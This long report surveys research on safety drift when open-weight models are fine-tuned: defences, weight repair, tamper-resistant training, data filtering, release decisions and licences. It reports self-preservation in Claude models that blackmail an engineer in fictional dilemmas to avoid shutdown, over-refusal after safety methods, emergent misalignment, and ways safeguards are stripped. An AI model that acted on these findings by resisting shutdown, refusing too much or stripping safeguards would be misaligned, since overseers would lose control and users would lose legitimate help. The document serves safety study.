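One method trains a model on 25,000 safe answers that clinicians have reviewed, together with a pool of unreviewed candidates, each with an adjustable weight. It lowers the weight of candidates that the model predicts poorly, because they fit badly with the safe answers. It then discards the lowest-ranked fifth and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

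For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new method raised the share of answers judged safe for patients from 57.3% to 69.3%, and the medical score from 15.1% to 19.0%. But discarding a random fifth of the training examples also raised the safe share, to 62.9%. This 5.6-point rise is larger than the new method's 4.6-point lead over its closest rival. Random deletion leaves the mix of good and bad examples about the same, so some of these differences probably come from shorter training or chance.

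### Adding safety examples

The simplest step during training is to mix in examples of safe behaviour. Shi and colleagues varied the proportion of these examples while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The share of the Llama model's answers that were safe for patients was 38.0% with no safety-oriented examples, 55.6% when they made up half the mixture, and 74.7% when they made up all of it. The medical score was highest at half (21.3%) and only 1.5 points lower when all the examples were safety-oriented. These comparisons don't include the original model, so they don't show how much of its original safety the model kept.

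In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model a new task without losing an old one. They first trained a pretrained Llama-2-7B for safety, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound alarming. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or programming.

Their preferred method, dark experience replay (DER), stores some of the safety prompts along with the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

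$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z) \sim \mathcal{B}}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the store, $z$ is the safe model's scores for prompt $x$, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores. Ordinary mixing trains the model only on the words of a refusal. DER also penalises changes in the probabilities the model assigns to all the alternatives, so each example provides more information. With 250 stored examples, the attack success rate after mathematics training was 0.5%, compared with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The mathematics score was lower, at 22.0% compared with 24.8%.

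DER may also keep a model overcautious or make it more so. In a harder test, Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the mathematics data with harmful examples. The DER model then refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary fine-tune. They don't report this rate for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal was already there.

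These researchers had all the data that taught their model to refuse, but someone who downloads Meta's chat model doesn't. Anyone with the weights can write some harmful prompts and record the chat model's own refusals and scores, which would be a reasonable substitute. Only a few examples may be needed. In the harder test, cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten examples restored refusals that had already been lost.

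### Limiting how far training moves the model

Other continual-learning methods restrict the changes that training makes. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how sensitive the safety behaviour is to each weight, then adds a penalty for moving the sensitive ones:

$$\sum_i \tfrac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

Another method, A-GEM, checks each update against stored safety examples. If the update would make the model worse on them, A-GEM removes the part responsible. Suppose the task gradient is $(3, -2)$ and the safety gradient is $(0, 1)$. Their dot product is negative, which means they conflict. A-GEM therefore changes the task gradient to $(3, 0)$, so the model still learns from the first component.

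Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety data. It runs the safe model alongside the one being fine-tuned on the user's own training examples and penalises differences between their internal states.

| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics score | Attack success after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
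| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

EWC lost most of the safety in one task and most of the skill in the other. It treats each weight separately, which may work poorly if refusals depend on combinations of many weights. LwF needs no safety data, but when a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, its attack success rate was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. Even well-meaning adapters may train on harmful data, since they may not have read every example in a large dataset.

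A simpler restriction, used in PPO, penalizes the model for diverging from the starting model, but results are mixed. In Bach and colleagues' tests, the penalty reduced Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate only from 36.7% to 33.5%. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, describe it as protective in long training runs. But averaged over all their runs on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 11.5% with the penalty and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Their penalty compares the fine-tuned and starting models' answers to the mathematics questions, so it may do little to preserve how the starting model responds to harmful requests.

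### Repairing the weights

Someone who adapts a model and finds the damage after training can try to repair it. SafeTune, a software library from Lexsi Labs, collects methods for doing this. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates SafeTune on the clinical assistant built from Llama-3.2-3B, which lost about a third of its refusals after training on 8,000 consultations. The assistant also began answering questions about making illegal drugs.

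The simplest repair, task arithmetic, uses the same addition and subtraction of weights as merging:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

In the library's examples, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is Meta's instruct model, and $\theta_{\text{aligned}}$ is the same model after extra training on public data about helpful and harmless answers. The repair therefore adds new safety training and doesn't reverse the fine-tuning. The strength $\alpha$ sets how much of the weight change from the extra training to add. If that training raised a weight by 0.10 and the clinical model has that weight at 0.50, a strength of 0.2 moves it to 0.52 and a strength of 1 moves it to 0.60.

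SafeMerge measures how closely each layer of the fine-tuned model aligns with the safety direction and blends in safer weights only where the alignment is too low. RESTA is another method that adds a safety vector.

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Clinical assistant | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
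| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMerge gave the best result but recovered only about half of the lost HarmBench refusals. RESTA left the model worse than before on AdvBench and the medical exam.

In a separate run, Seth and colleagues applied task arithmetic at full strength. Refusals fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The safety patch had probably broken the model, and a model that writes nonsense doesn't refuse. Fine-tuning leaves the weights near a low point of the medical loss, where the damage from moving away grows roughly with the square of the distance. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 1 would then cause about 25 times as much damage. Someone adapting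 a model should therefore try several strengths, choose one using some of the test prompts, and measure the result on others.

A repaired model may also refuse too much. Another Llama-3.2-3B model, trained on programming, refused 13.6% of harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. Task arithmetic raised this to 68.0%. Negative preference optimisation, which trains the model away from harmful answers, raised it to 99.1%, above the original model's 78.1%. This could reflect a real improvement or excessive refusal, because the average includes only harmful requests and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

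### Testing again

Published rankings are a poor guide to which method will work on a particular model. Lisa, a method that also trains on safety data, held the attack success rate to 1.8% in Alssum and colleagues' harder mathematics test, but it barely outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in Seth and colleagues' comparison. The damage that fine-tuning does to safety is just as hard to predict. Training on programming lowered average refusals by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B but by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B.

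The retest has to cover the task the model will be used for. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairing the weights raised general refusals to 93.5%, above the original rate, so someone who ran only the general test would have concluded that the repair had fully worked. But 91.7% of answers to the lending prompts still used a protected characteristic.

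Seth and colleagues also describe a collapse in fair-lending refusals from 8.3% to zero, but the rise in biased answers is better evidence. All the lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none.

Adding steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, reduced the biased share to 83.3%. But steering doesn't change the weights, so anyone who received only the model file would not get this improvement.

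### What an adapter needs

Someone with one good graphics card can run most of these methods. Shi and colleagues' full procedure took seven to eight hours on a single RTX 5090, a consumer card. Data and access are harder to get than the hardware.

| Method | What the adapter must have |
|---|---|
| Filtering by gradient | The training data and about 51% more computing |
| Shi and colleagues' selection | Thousands of safe examples reviewed by clinicians |
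| SAFE-DRIFT | Reference prompts that cover the behaviour to be kept |
| DER and A-GEM | Safety examples; DER also needs the safe model's scores |
| LwF and divergence penalties | The original model, running alongside the new one |
| Task arithmetic and SafeMerge | The original model and a safer version with the same architecture |

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service can choose the data, but usually can't change the training objective or edit the weights. A hobbyist who downloads someone else's derivative has the weights but often not the training data, so repair may be the only practical option. Seth and colleagues tested repairs only on models they had fine-tuned themselves, and leave open whether the same advice works for a model with an unknown history.

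### Opinions and character

Most of this research measures refusals, but a method that preserves refusals can still let a model's character change. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct answers to school mathematics problems, then gave it questions that test for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. After long ordinary fine-tuning, the model more often chose answers typical of those traits.

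Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to some of the training prompts, so that the model associates bad behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to misbehave without it. In long training runs, it limited the rise in successful jailbreaks, but personality scores changed about as much as under ordinary fine-tuning.

The divergence penalty prevented any significant change in the personality scores, even though it had not reduced jailbreaks on average. ORPO, which adds a term to the ordinary loss that favours safe answers over unsafe ones, also prevented significant changes. But in the longest runs, mathematics accuracy was only 60.0% with ORPO, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting. Personality questions are also limited evidence, because a model's description of itself doesn't always match its behaviour.

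Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice, then checked for harmful answers to unrelated questions. Penalising divergence from the original model was quite effective, but it hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Mixing random harmless examples into the training data helped less and made the answers less coherent.

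Choosing those examples carefully worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by comparing its loss under models they had deliberately misaligned with its loss under the aligned model:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}}$$

Without the small constant that the full formula adds to the denominator, an example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, and one with losses of 1.1 and 1.0 scores 0.1. The higher-scoring example is more useful because a misaligned model would predict it less well, so training on it discourages misalignment. The researchers also removed refusals, which had made answers to general questions less coherent, from the selection.

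Few hobbyists will train several misaligned models just to choose their data. They may not have to, because the selected examples were meant to protect against a dataset that none of the misaligned models had seen. A developer could probably select the examples once and publish them with the base model.

None of these studies tests whether a method preserves political opinions. SAFE-DRIFT could in principle preserve them if the reference prompts included political questions. It would then also preserve any slanted answers the original model gave, so anyone adapting the model would first have to decide which answers to keep.

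## Can a developer build in values that survive modification?

Developers can make some specialised knowledge hard to restore after release by keeping it out of a model's training data. Nobody has shown that they can make refusals or values similarly hard to remove, and people who want to remove them can still do so with further training. Values taught early have outlasted some ordinary later training, but the few experiments on this have had conflicting results.

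People who download a model may not use methods that preserve its safety, so the developer has to build any lasting protection into the weights before release.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying information in the model, so anyone who removes the refusals can get it. Filtering the pretraining data aims to keep that information out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with published biology that researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

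The filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those it labels dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. That was 8.4% of the pretraining documents, probably including a lot of harmless biology, but the model's scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

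The researchers measured what the models knew using the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous subjects. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, which scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

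The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, but it quickly disabled a leading post-training safeguard.

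O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt. A post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood the hardest test. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics instead of lowering them.

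It is unclear how well filtering works in larger models. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective when OpenAI researchers applied it to gpt-oss, and they suspect the details of the method matter. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. Filtering may also be a poor fit for computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

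### Making safeguards costly to remove

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that already has the knowledge. Ordinary alignment training makes the current weights $\theta$ safe. One kind of tamper-resistant training also simulates what someone might do to those weights later:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ability}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(A(\theta))\big]$$

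Here $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning, and $L_{\text{safety}}$ is high if that model answers harmful requests. Training therefore favors weights that stay safe after the simulated change. But the objective covers only the changes the developer simulates. If every simulation stops after 100 steps, the objective doesn't reward a model for being safe after 1,000.

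Circuit breaking, the safeguard that failed after training on Wikipedia articles, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. If $h_0(x)$ is the original model's internal state for a request and $h_\theta(x)$ is the new state, a simple version of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}} \max\big(0, \cos(h_\theta(x), h_0(x))\big)$$

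The first term keeps the state for harmless requests unchanged, while the second pushes the state for harmful requests until it is perpendicular to the original. If the original state was $(1, 0)$, the new one might be $(0, 1)$, and later layers that relied on the first number would receive a zero. But the knowledge may still be in the weights, which would explain why a little further training can make it usable again.

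In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove refusals. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. This limit excluded models that the tampering had badly damaged.

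The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully, specifically and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst result, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences such as circuit breaking and the simulation method.

Each worst result is the highest of up to 360 attempts. Using the highest result is a reasonable way to judge what a determined person could achieve, but it greatly overstates the harm a typical derivative is likely to cause.

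More alignment training doesn't reliably make refusals harder to remove either. Hossain and colleagues compared the resistance of pretrained models with that of versions that had been trained further, and the ranking in the Llama-3 family was reversed in the Qwen3 family.

Developers' own tests also tend to overstate how long their defences last. Papers that propose a defence often report that it lasts for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers find that the best ones last several hundred.

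Casper and colleagues argue that a defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, because enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. Raising the cost would stop some people, but only one person has to pay it and share the modified model. If removing a safeguard costs $10,000 and 5,000 people download the result, the cost is $2 per person.

### The safety gap and worst-case testing

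The safety gap is the difference between the dangerous things a model can do with its safeguards removed and those it will do with them intact. Tse and colleagues, citing work by Dombrowski and colleagues, report that this gap widens as models get larger.

Suppose that, without refusals, a small model could answer 20 of 100 dangerous questions and a large one could answer 70. If each answers only two when released, they would look equally safe in a test of refusals. The gap between what each model answers before and after its refusals are removed is 18 questions for the small one and 68 for the large one. Better refusals would slightly widen that gap, while successful filtering of the training data would narrow it by reducing what the model can answer.

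A developer can estimate the danger of a modified model by removing the safeguards itself before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. The modified model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

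This kind of test assumes the safeguards will fail and estimates how much worse the world would be with the stripped model in it. O'Brien and colleagues correctly say that their own tests give only a lower bound on what someone could extract, since better methods or data may emerge later. Tse and colleagues go too far when they describe such tests as giving an upper bound.

These tests also measure a model's capabilities rather than its inclinations. A developer could conclude that no derivative of its model would help much with a biological weapon and still not know whether derivatives will flatter users or encourage self-harm.

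### Why values are harder to protect than facts

Filtering training data works much less well on a model's behaviour than on its knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing text about a whole scientific field can create a lasting safeguard, but that filtering to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content. They found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

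Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency doesn't require precise knowledge. A model that has never seen a particular laboratory technique is unlikely to work it out from a few hints, but examples of rudeness are very common.

A model's values are tendencies to prefer some responses over others it could also give. A model has to know what cruelty is to recognise and avoid it, and that knowledge is most of what it would need to be cruel. A model that argues well for stricter immigration rules probably knows the arguments against them. Changing its position mostly means changing which of two familiar answers it prefers. That may take little data, as when 50 answers about workplace management shifted GPT-4.1's politics.

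Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared removing bad examples from the training text with adding good ones. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned option for what an AI assistant would do in high-stakes situations. An ordinary pretrained model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

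The developer's best chance of shaping a model's values therefore seems to be teaching the ones it wants rather than hiding the alternatives, though the taught values may not survive later modification.

### New situations and new training

A value generalises if the original model also acts on it in unfamiliar situations, and survives if the model still acts on it after someone has changed the weights. Neither guarantees the other. A model might behave well in every dilemma a tester can invent, then stop behaving well after a week of training on sales calls. A narrow habit, such as always ending with a disclaimer, might survive that training without affecting any other behaviour.

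*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence of generalisation. The Anthropic researchers tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

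A very different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well with a small fraction of the text. Training on it also improved behaviour on a broader test, which makes it more likely that the model had learned something general.

The evidence about survival is more limited. Kutasov and colleagues trained some versions of a small Claude model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then put all the versions through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Fine-tuning on a hospital's billing records would not do that, and someone who wanted a ruthless model would train it in the opposite direction.

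Tice and colleagues tested survival more directly by giving all their models the same post-training, which included more than 2 million example conversations. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the added documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, post-training removed most of the differences in personality scores, so the documents had a more lasting effect on choices than on general character.

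Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 1.86 million conversations about Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed about the same, which they take as evidence that values from pretraining are robust. But the same was true of the models without the added documents. The extra training seems to have had little effect on any of the models, perhaps partly because they had already seen the multiple-choice material. It therefore can't show that values from pretraining last longer than values from ordinary alignment training.

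All the models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model with the added documents was no more resistant than the others.

### When a taught value fades

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that a value could fade after harmless training too. They taught one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compassion for animals with invented reports and policy documents, and another with questions paired with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows both versions' scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

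| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Taught with documents | Taught with questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| About 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to half a point. This was partly because the other model improved, which is odd, since the ordinary examples had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of those examples explains the improvement, and in another experiment ordinary instruction training also raised a pretrained model's score. The test evidently measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The comparison also lacks a model that was never taught about animals, so we can't tell from it how much of the value remained in either version.

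According to the paper's list of contributions, the gains survive later fine-tuning, but these scores support the abstract's more cautious statement that the advantage disappears. Training on the animal documents also made a model more compassionate towards people, and this gain did last, as the model was still ahead of a comparison model after further instruction training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they taught the value to a model that could already follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues started from pretrained models. That can't be the full explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also ran an experiment that started from the pretrained Llama, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score.

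The amount of text may matter more. Tice and colleagues' main model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of added documents, roughly a thousand times as many as the animal-welfare model. If models tend to keep what they learned from larger datasets, as the elasticity account predicts, the effects of the smaller intervention should fade sooner. The studies also tested different values in different ways, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

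A better experiment would teach many values by the same method and then give every model the same further training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) has already done the first part, fine-tuning pretrained models on 66 separate values with 5,000 examples for each. Training these models on the same customer-service transcripts would show which values last, and whether those that generalise best are also the most likely to last.

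### What should a release decision assume?

Tse and colleagues recommend that a developer assess a range of likely derivatives, not only the model it is about to publish. Most of those derivatives will be ordinary adaptations, and the developer can make some of these itself by fine-tuning the model on several common datasets in several languages and compressing the results. Testing them would give users a more realistic idea of what to expect than the base model's score does.

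The developer of a popular model should also assume that someone will remove its refusals on purpose. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If one in 10,000 were an attempt to remove safeguards, there would be about 15 attempts, and only one would have to work well for everyone else to be able to download the result. Tse and colleagues therefore reserve unrestricted release for models whose risk is acceptable both in their original form and with their safeguards removed.

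The risk a release adds depends on what people can already get. A stripped model that is no more capable than existing ones adds little danger. But judging each release this way can let risk build up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that are each 5% more capable than the last increase capability by 63% in total.

A developer shouldn't count on a model's values surviving in every copy, even if it released the model because of those values. They may well persist when someone trains the model on unrelated material, although the animal-welfare results make even that uncertain. They are unlikely to persist when someone deliberately trains the model to have different values.

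If a model is too risky to release immediately but not risky enough to rule out release, Tse and colleagues suggest opening access in stages. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people gained access through the company's service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until that last step, the company could fix a fault for everyone or decide not to publish the weights.

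## Can a licence carry ethical commitments to every copy?

A developer can publish a model under a licence that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a copy to pass the prohibition on. The licence may give the developer grounds to act against people who break its terms, but it doesn't keep a derivative's behaviour the same as the original's. Many people also drop the terms when they share a model or build software with it.

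### How the terms reach strangers

A licence permits something that the owner could otherwise legally forbid, such as copying a work. The owner can attach conditions to this permission and withdraw it from anyone who breaks them. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, work this way for Gemma models other than Gemma 4.

Google's terms for Gemma forbid illegal uses and those listed in a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Anyone who shares a Gemma model or a derivative must include these restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with the recipients, and give them a copy of Google's terms. Using the model counts as accepting the terms, so Google claims to have an agreement even with people it doesn't know about. If someone breaches the agreement, Google can end it, and that person must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives that they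 control.

Google's definition of a derivative includes a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. But the outputs themselves are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them. If a user posts 10,000 Gemma answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, Google would find it hard to show that the stranger had agreed to anything. According to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), Meta dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other language models in the Llama 3.1 licence. A derivative's obligations therefore depend on which Llama version its maker started from.

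### Four sets of terms

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, add restrictions on use to an ordinary open licence. They prohibit uses such as surveillance and generating misinformation (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026). One widely used version, BigScience OpenRAIL-M, lets people release a derivative under different terms, provided that these include at least the same use restrictions (licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB).

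Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which took effect on 5 April 2025 according to Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), incorporates an Acceptable Use Policy and requires an attribution notice in every copy. The OSAI Index (2025) notes that the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise this licence as open. The Initiative's definition of open source rules out restrictions on what people use software for.

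Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, has no such restrictions, though it withdraws its patent permissions from anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Duties of someone who shares a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | A specific list | Include at least the same use restrictions |
| Gemma terms (not Gemma 4) | Illegal uses and those in Google's policy | Include the restrictions as an enforceable provision, supply the terms and mark changed files |
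| Llama 4 licence | Illegal uses and those in Meta's policy | Supply the licence, keep Meta's notice and start the model's name with "Llama" |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Supply the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files |

Google and Meta have both moved some newer models to Apache 2.0. Gemma 4 is the first Gemma family under that licence, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). In another announcement, also titled *Gemma 4*, Google cites developers' feedback and a wish to avoid "restrictive barriers". Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026), but kept more control over a much larger model two months later. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", under which many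 developers can use the model for free.

### The comparison with copyleft

Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), let anyone change and share a program but require them to release modified versions under the same terms. RAILs adopt this rule only for their use restrictions. A company can charge for its modified model or add its own terms, as long as its licence includes the same use restrictions.

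Copyleft protects legal freedoms, which the licence itself grants. If a tenth-generation copy of a program comes with the original terms and the source code, its users have the freedoms the first author intended. Ethical commitments are different, because a model can be distributed in full compliance with its licence and still answer requests that its parent model refused. The clinical assistant that Seth and colleagues made from Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, lost about a third of its refusals. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires anyone who distributes such a model to include a notice and follow the Acceptable Use Policy, but a distributor could do both without restoring any of the lost refusals.

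A licence can also forbid people to remove safeguards, so that deliberate removal is a breach however they use the model. Accidental drift is harder to prohibit. A clause might require a derivative's attack success rate to stay within five percentage points of the base model's, but it would also have to specify the test requests, the judge and the settings. Since safety scores can vary between training runs that differ only in random seed, a careful developer could breach the clause by chance.

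### A chain of three derivatives

Suppose a developer publishes a model under terms like Gemma's. Ana fine-tunes it and publishes the result with the restrictions attached. Ben fine-tunes Ana's model, leaves the restrictions out and labels his version Apache 2.0. Chloe compresses Ben's version and shares it under the same label. A fraudster downloads Chloe's copy and uses it to write scam messages, which the original terms forbid.

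The developer has no claim against Ana, who did what the terms required. Ben breached the terms, because he received them with Ana's model and didn't pass them on. The developer can end his permission and demand that he delete his copies. Ana may have a claim against him too, since the terms required her to include the restrictions in her agreement with him. But Ben only has to delete the copies he controls, so neither claim removes the model from Chloe's computer.

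Chloe never saw the restrictions. The developer's terms treat use as acceptance, but a court might well refuse to hold her to an agreement she had no reason to know about. If the developer sent her the terms and she kept sharing the model, it would have a stronger case.

Copyright would help the developer more, because it binds people who have not agreed to a contract. If the developer owns the copyright in the weights, Ben could not license them under Apache 2.0, and Chloe infringes by copying them even though she acted in good faith. She would also struggle to recover her losses from Ben, since Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty that he had the right to license the model.

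The fraudster is already breaking the criminal law, so the licence adds little. The victims have no agreement with anyone in the chain and usually couldn't enforce the licence's terms. Google also reserves a right in its terms to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which could work on a hosted service but not on a file on the fraudster's laptop.

### Does copyright protect weights?

In the United States, copyright protects original expression by a human author. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone doesn't earn protection. Sceptics argue that weights aren't original human expression, because an algorithm calculates them and nobody chooses the numbers, so the cost of training is irrelevant.

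The case for copyright protection for weights is that people choose the data, the network's design and the training goals, and that the weights function as part of a computer program, which copyright covers. Those choices may well be creative, but it is less clear that billions of calculated numbers express them the way a program's code expresses its author's choices.

Jewitt and colleagues consider the law fairly settled when developers distribute models as part of applications, because the models act as software components and courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences through copyright. But a court can enforce a licence for human-written code without deciding whether model weights are copyrightable.

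Whether copyright protects weights also matters when a model's files lack the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues warn that ordinary copyright may then apply, so that only the author may copy the model. If copyright doesn't protect weights, that default ban doesn't exist either, and a developer has to rely mainly on contracts with people who accepted the terms.

### How often people keep the terms

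Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 linked pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in about 48,000 pairs (15%), mostly from restrictive terms to permissive or copyleft ones. When a child model dropped the Gemma terms, for example, its new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are both permissive. A switch to copyleft also drops the use restrictions, because the GPL makes derivatives keep its terms but doesn't limit how people use them.

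The rate among restricted models may well be higher than 15%, since the links include many parents whose permissive licences had no use restrictions to lose. But makers chose these labels, and some changes could be mistakes. A new label doesn't release a derivative from its parent's terms.

Longpre and colleagues appear to report the opposite trend. They write that, as a share of downloads, licences with acceptable-use policies have mainly replaced licences that allow any use. But in their yearly figures, the share with such policies fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. The claim can hold for the whole period from 2020 only if most of the growth came before 2024.

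Even steady growth in restricted licences' share of downloads would be compatible with Laufer and colleagues' finding, because they count every link equally, while Longpre and colleagues count downloads. If permissive models on a site have 900,000 downloads and a new model with use restrictions gets 300,000, the restricted share is 25%. If 100 people then make derivatives without the restrictions, and each derivative gets 100 downloads, that share falls only to 24.8%. Restricted licences would still have grown from nothing to almost a quarter of downloads, even though every derivative dropped the restrictions.

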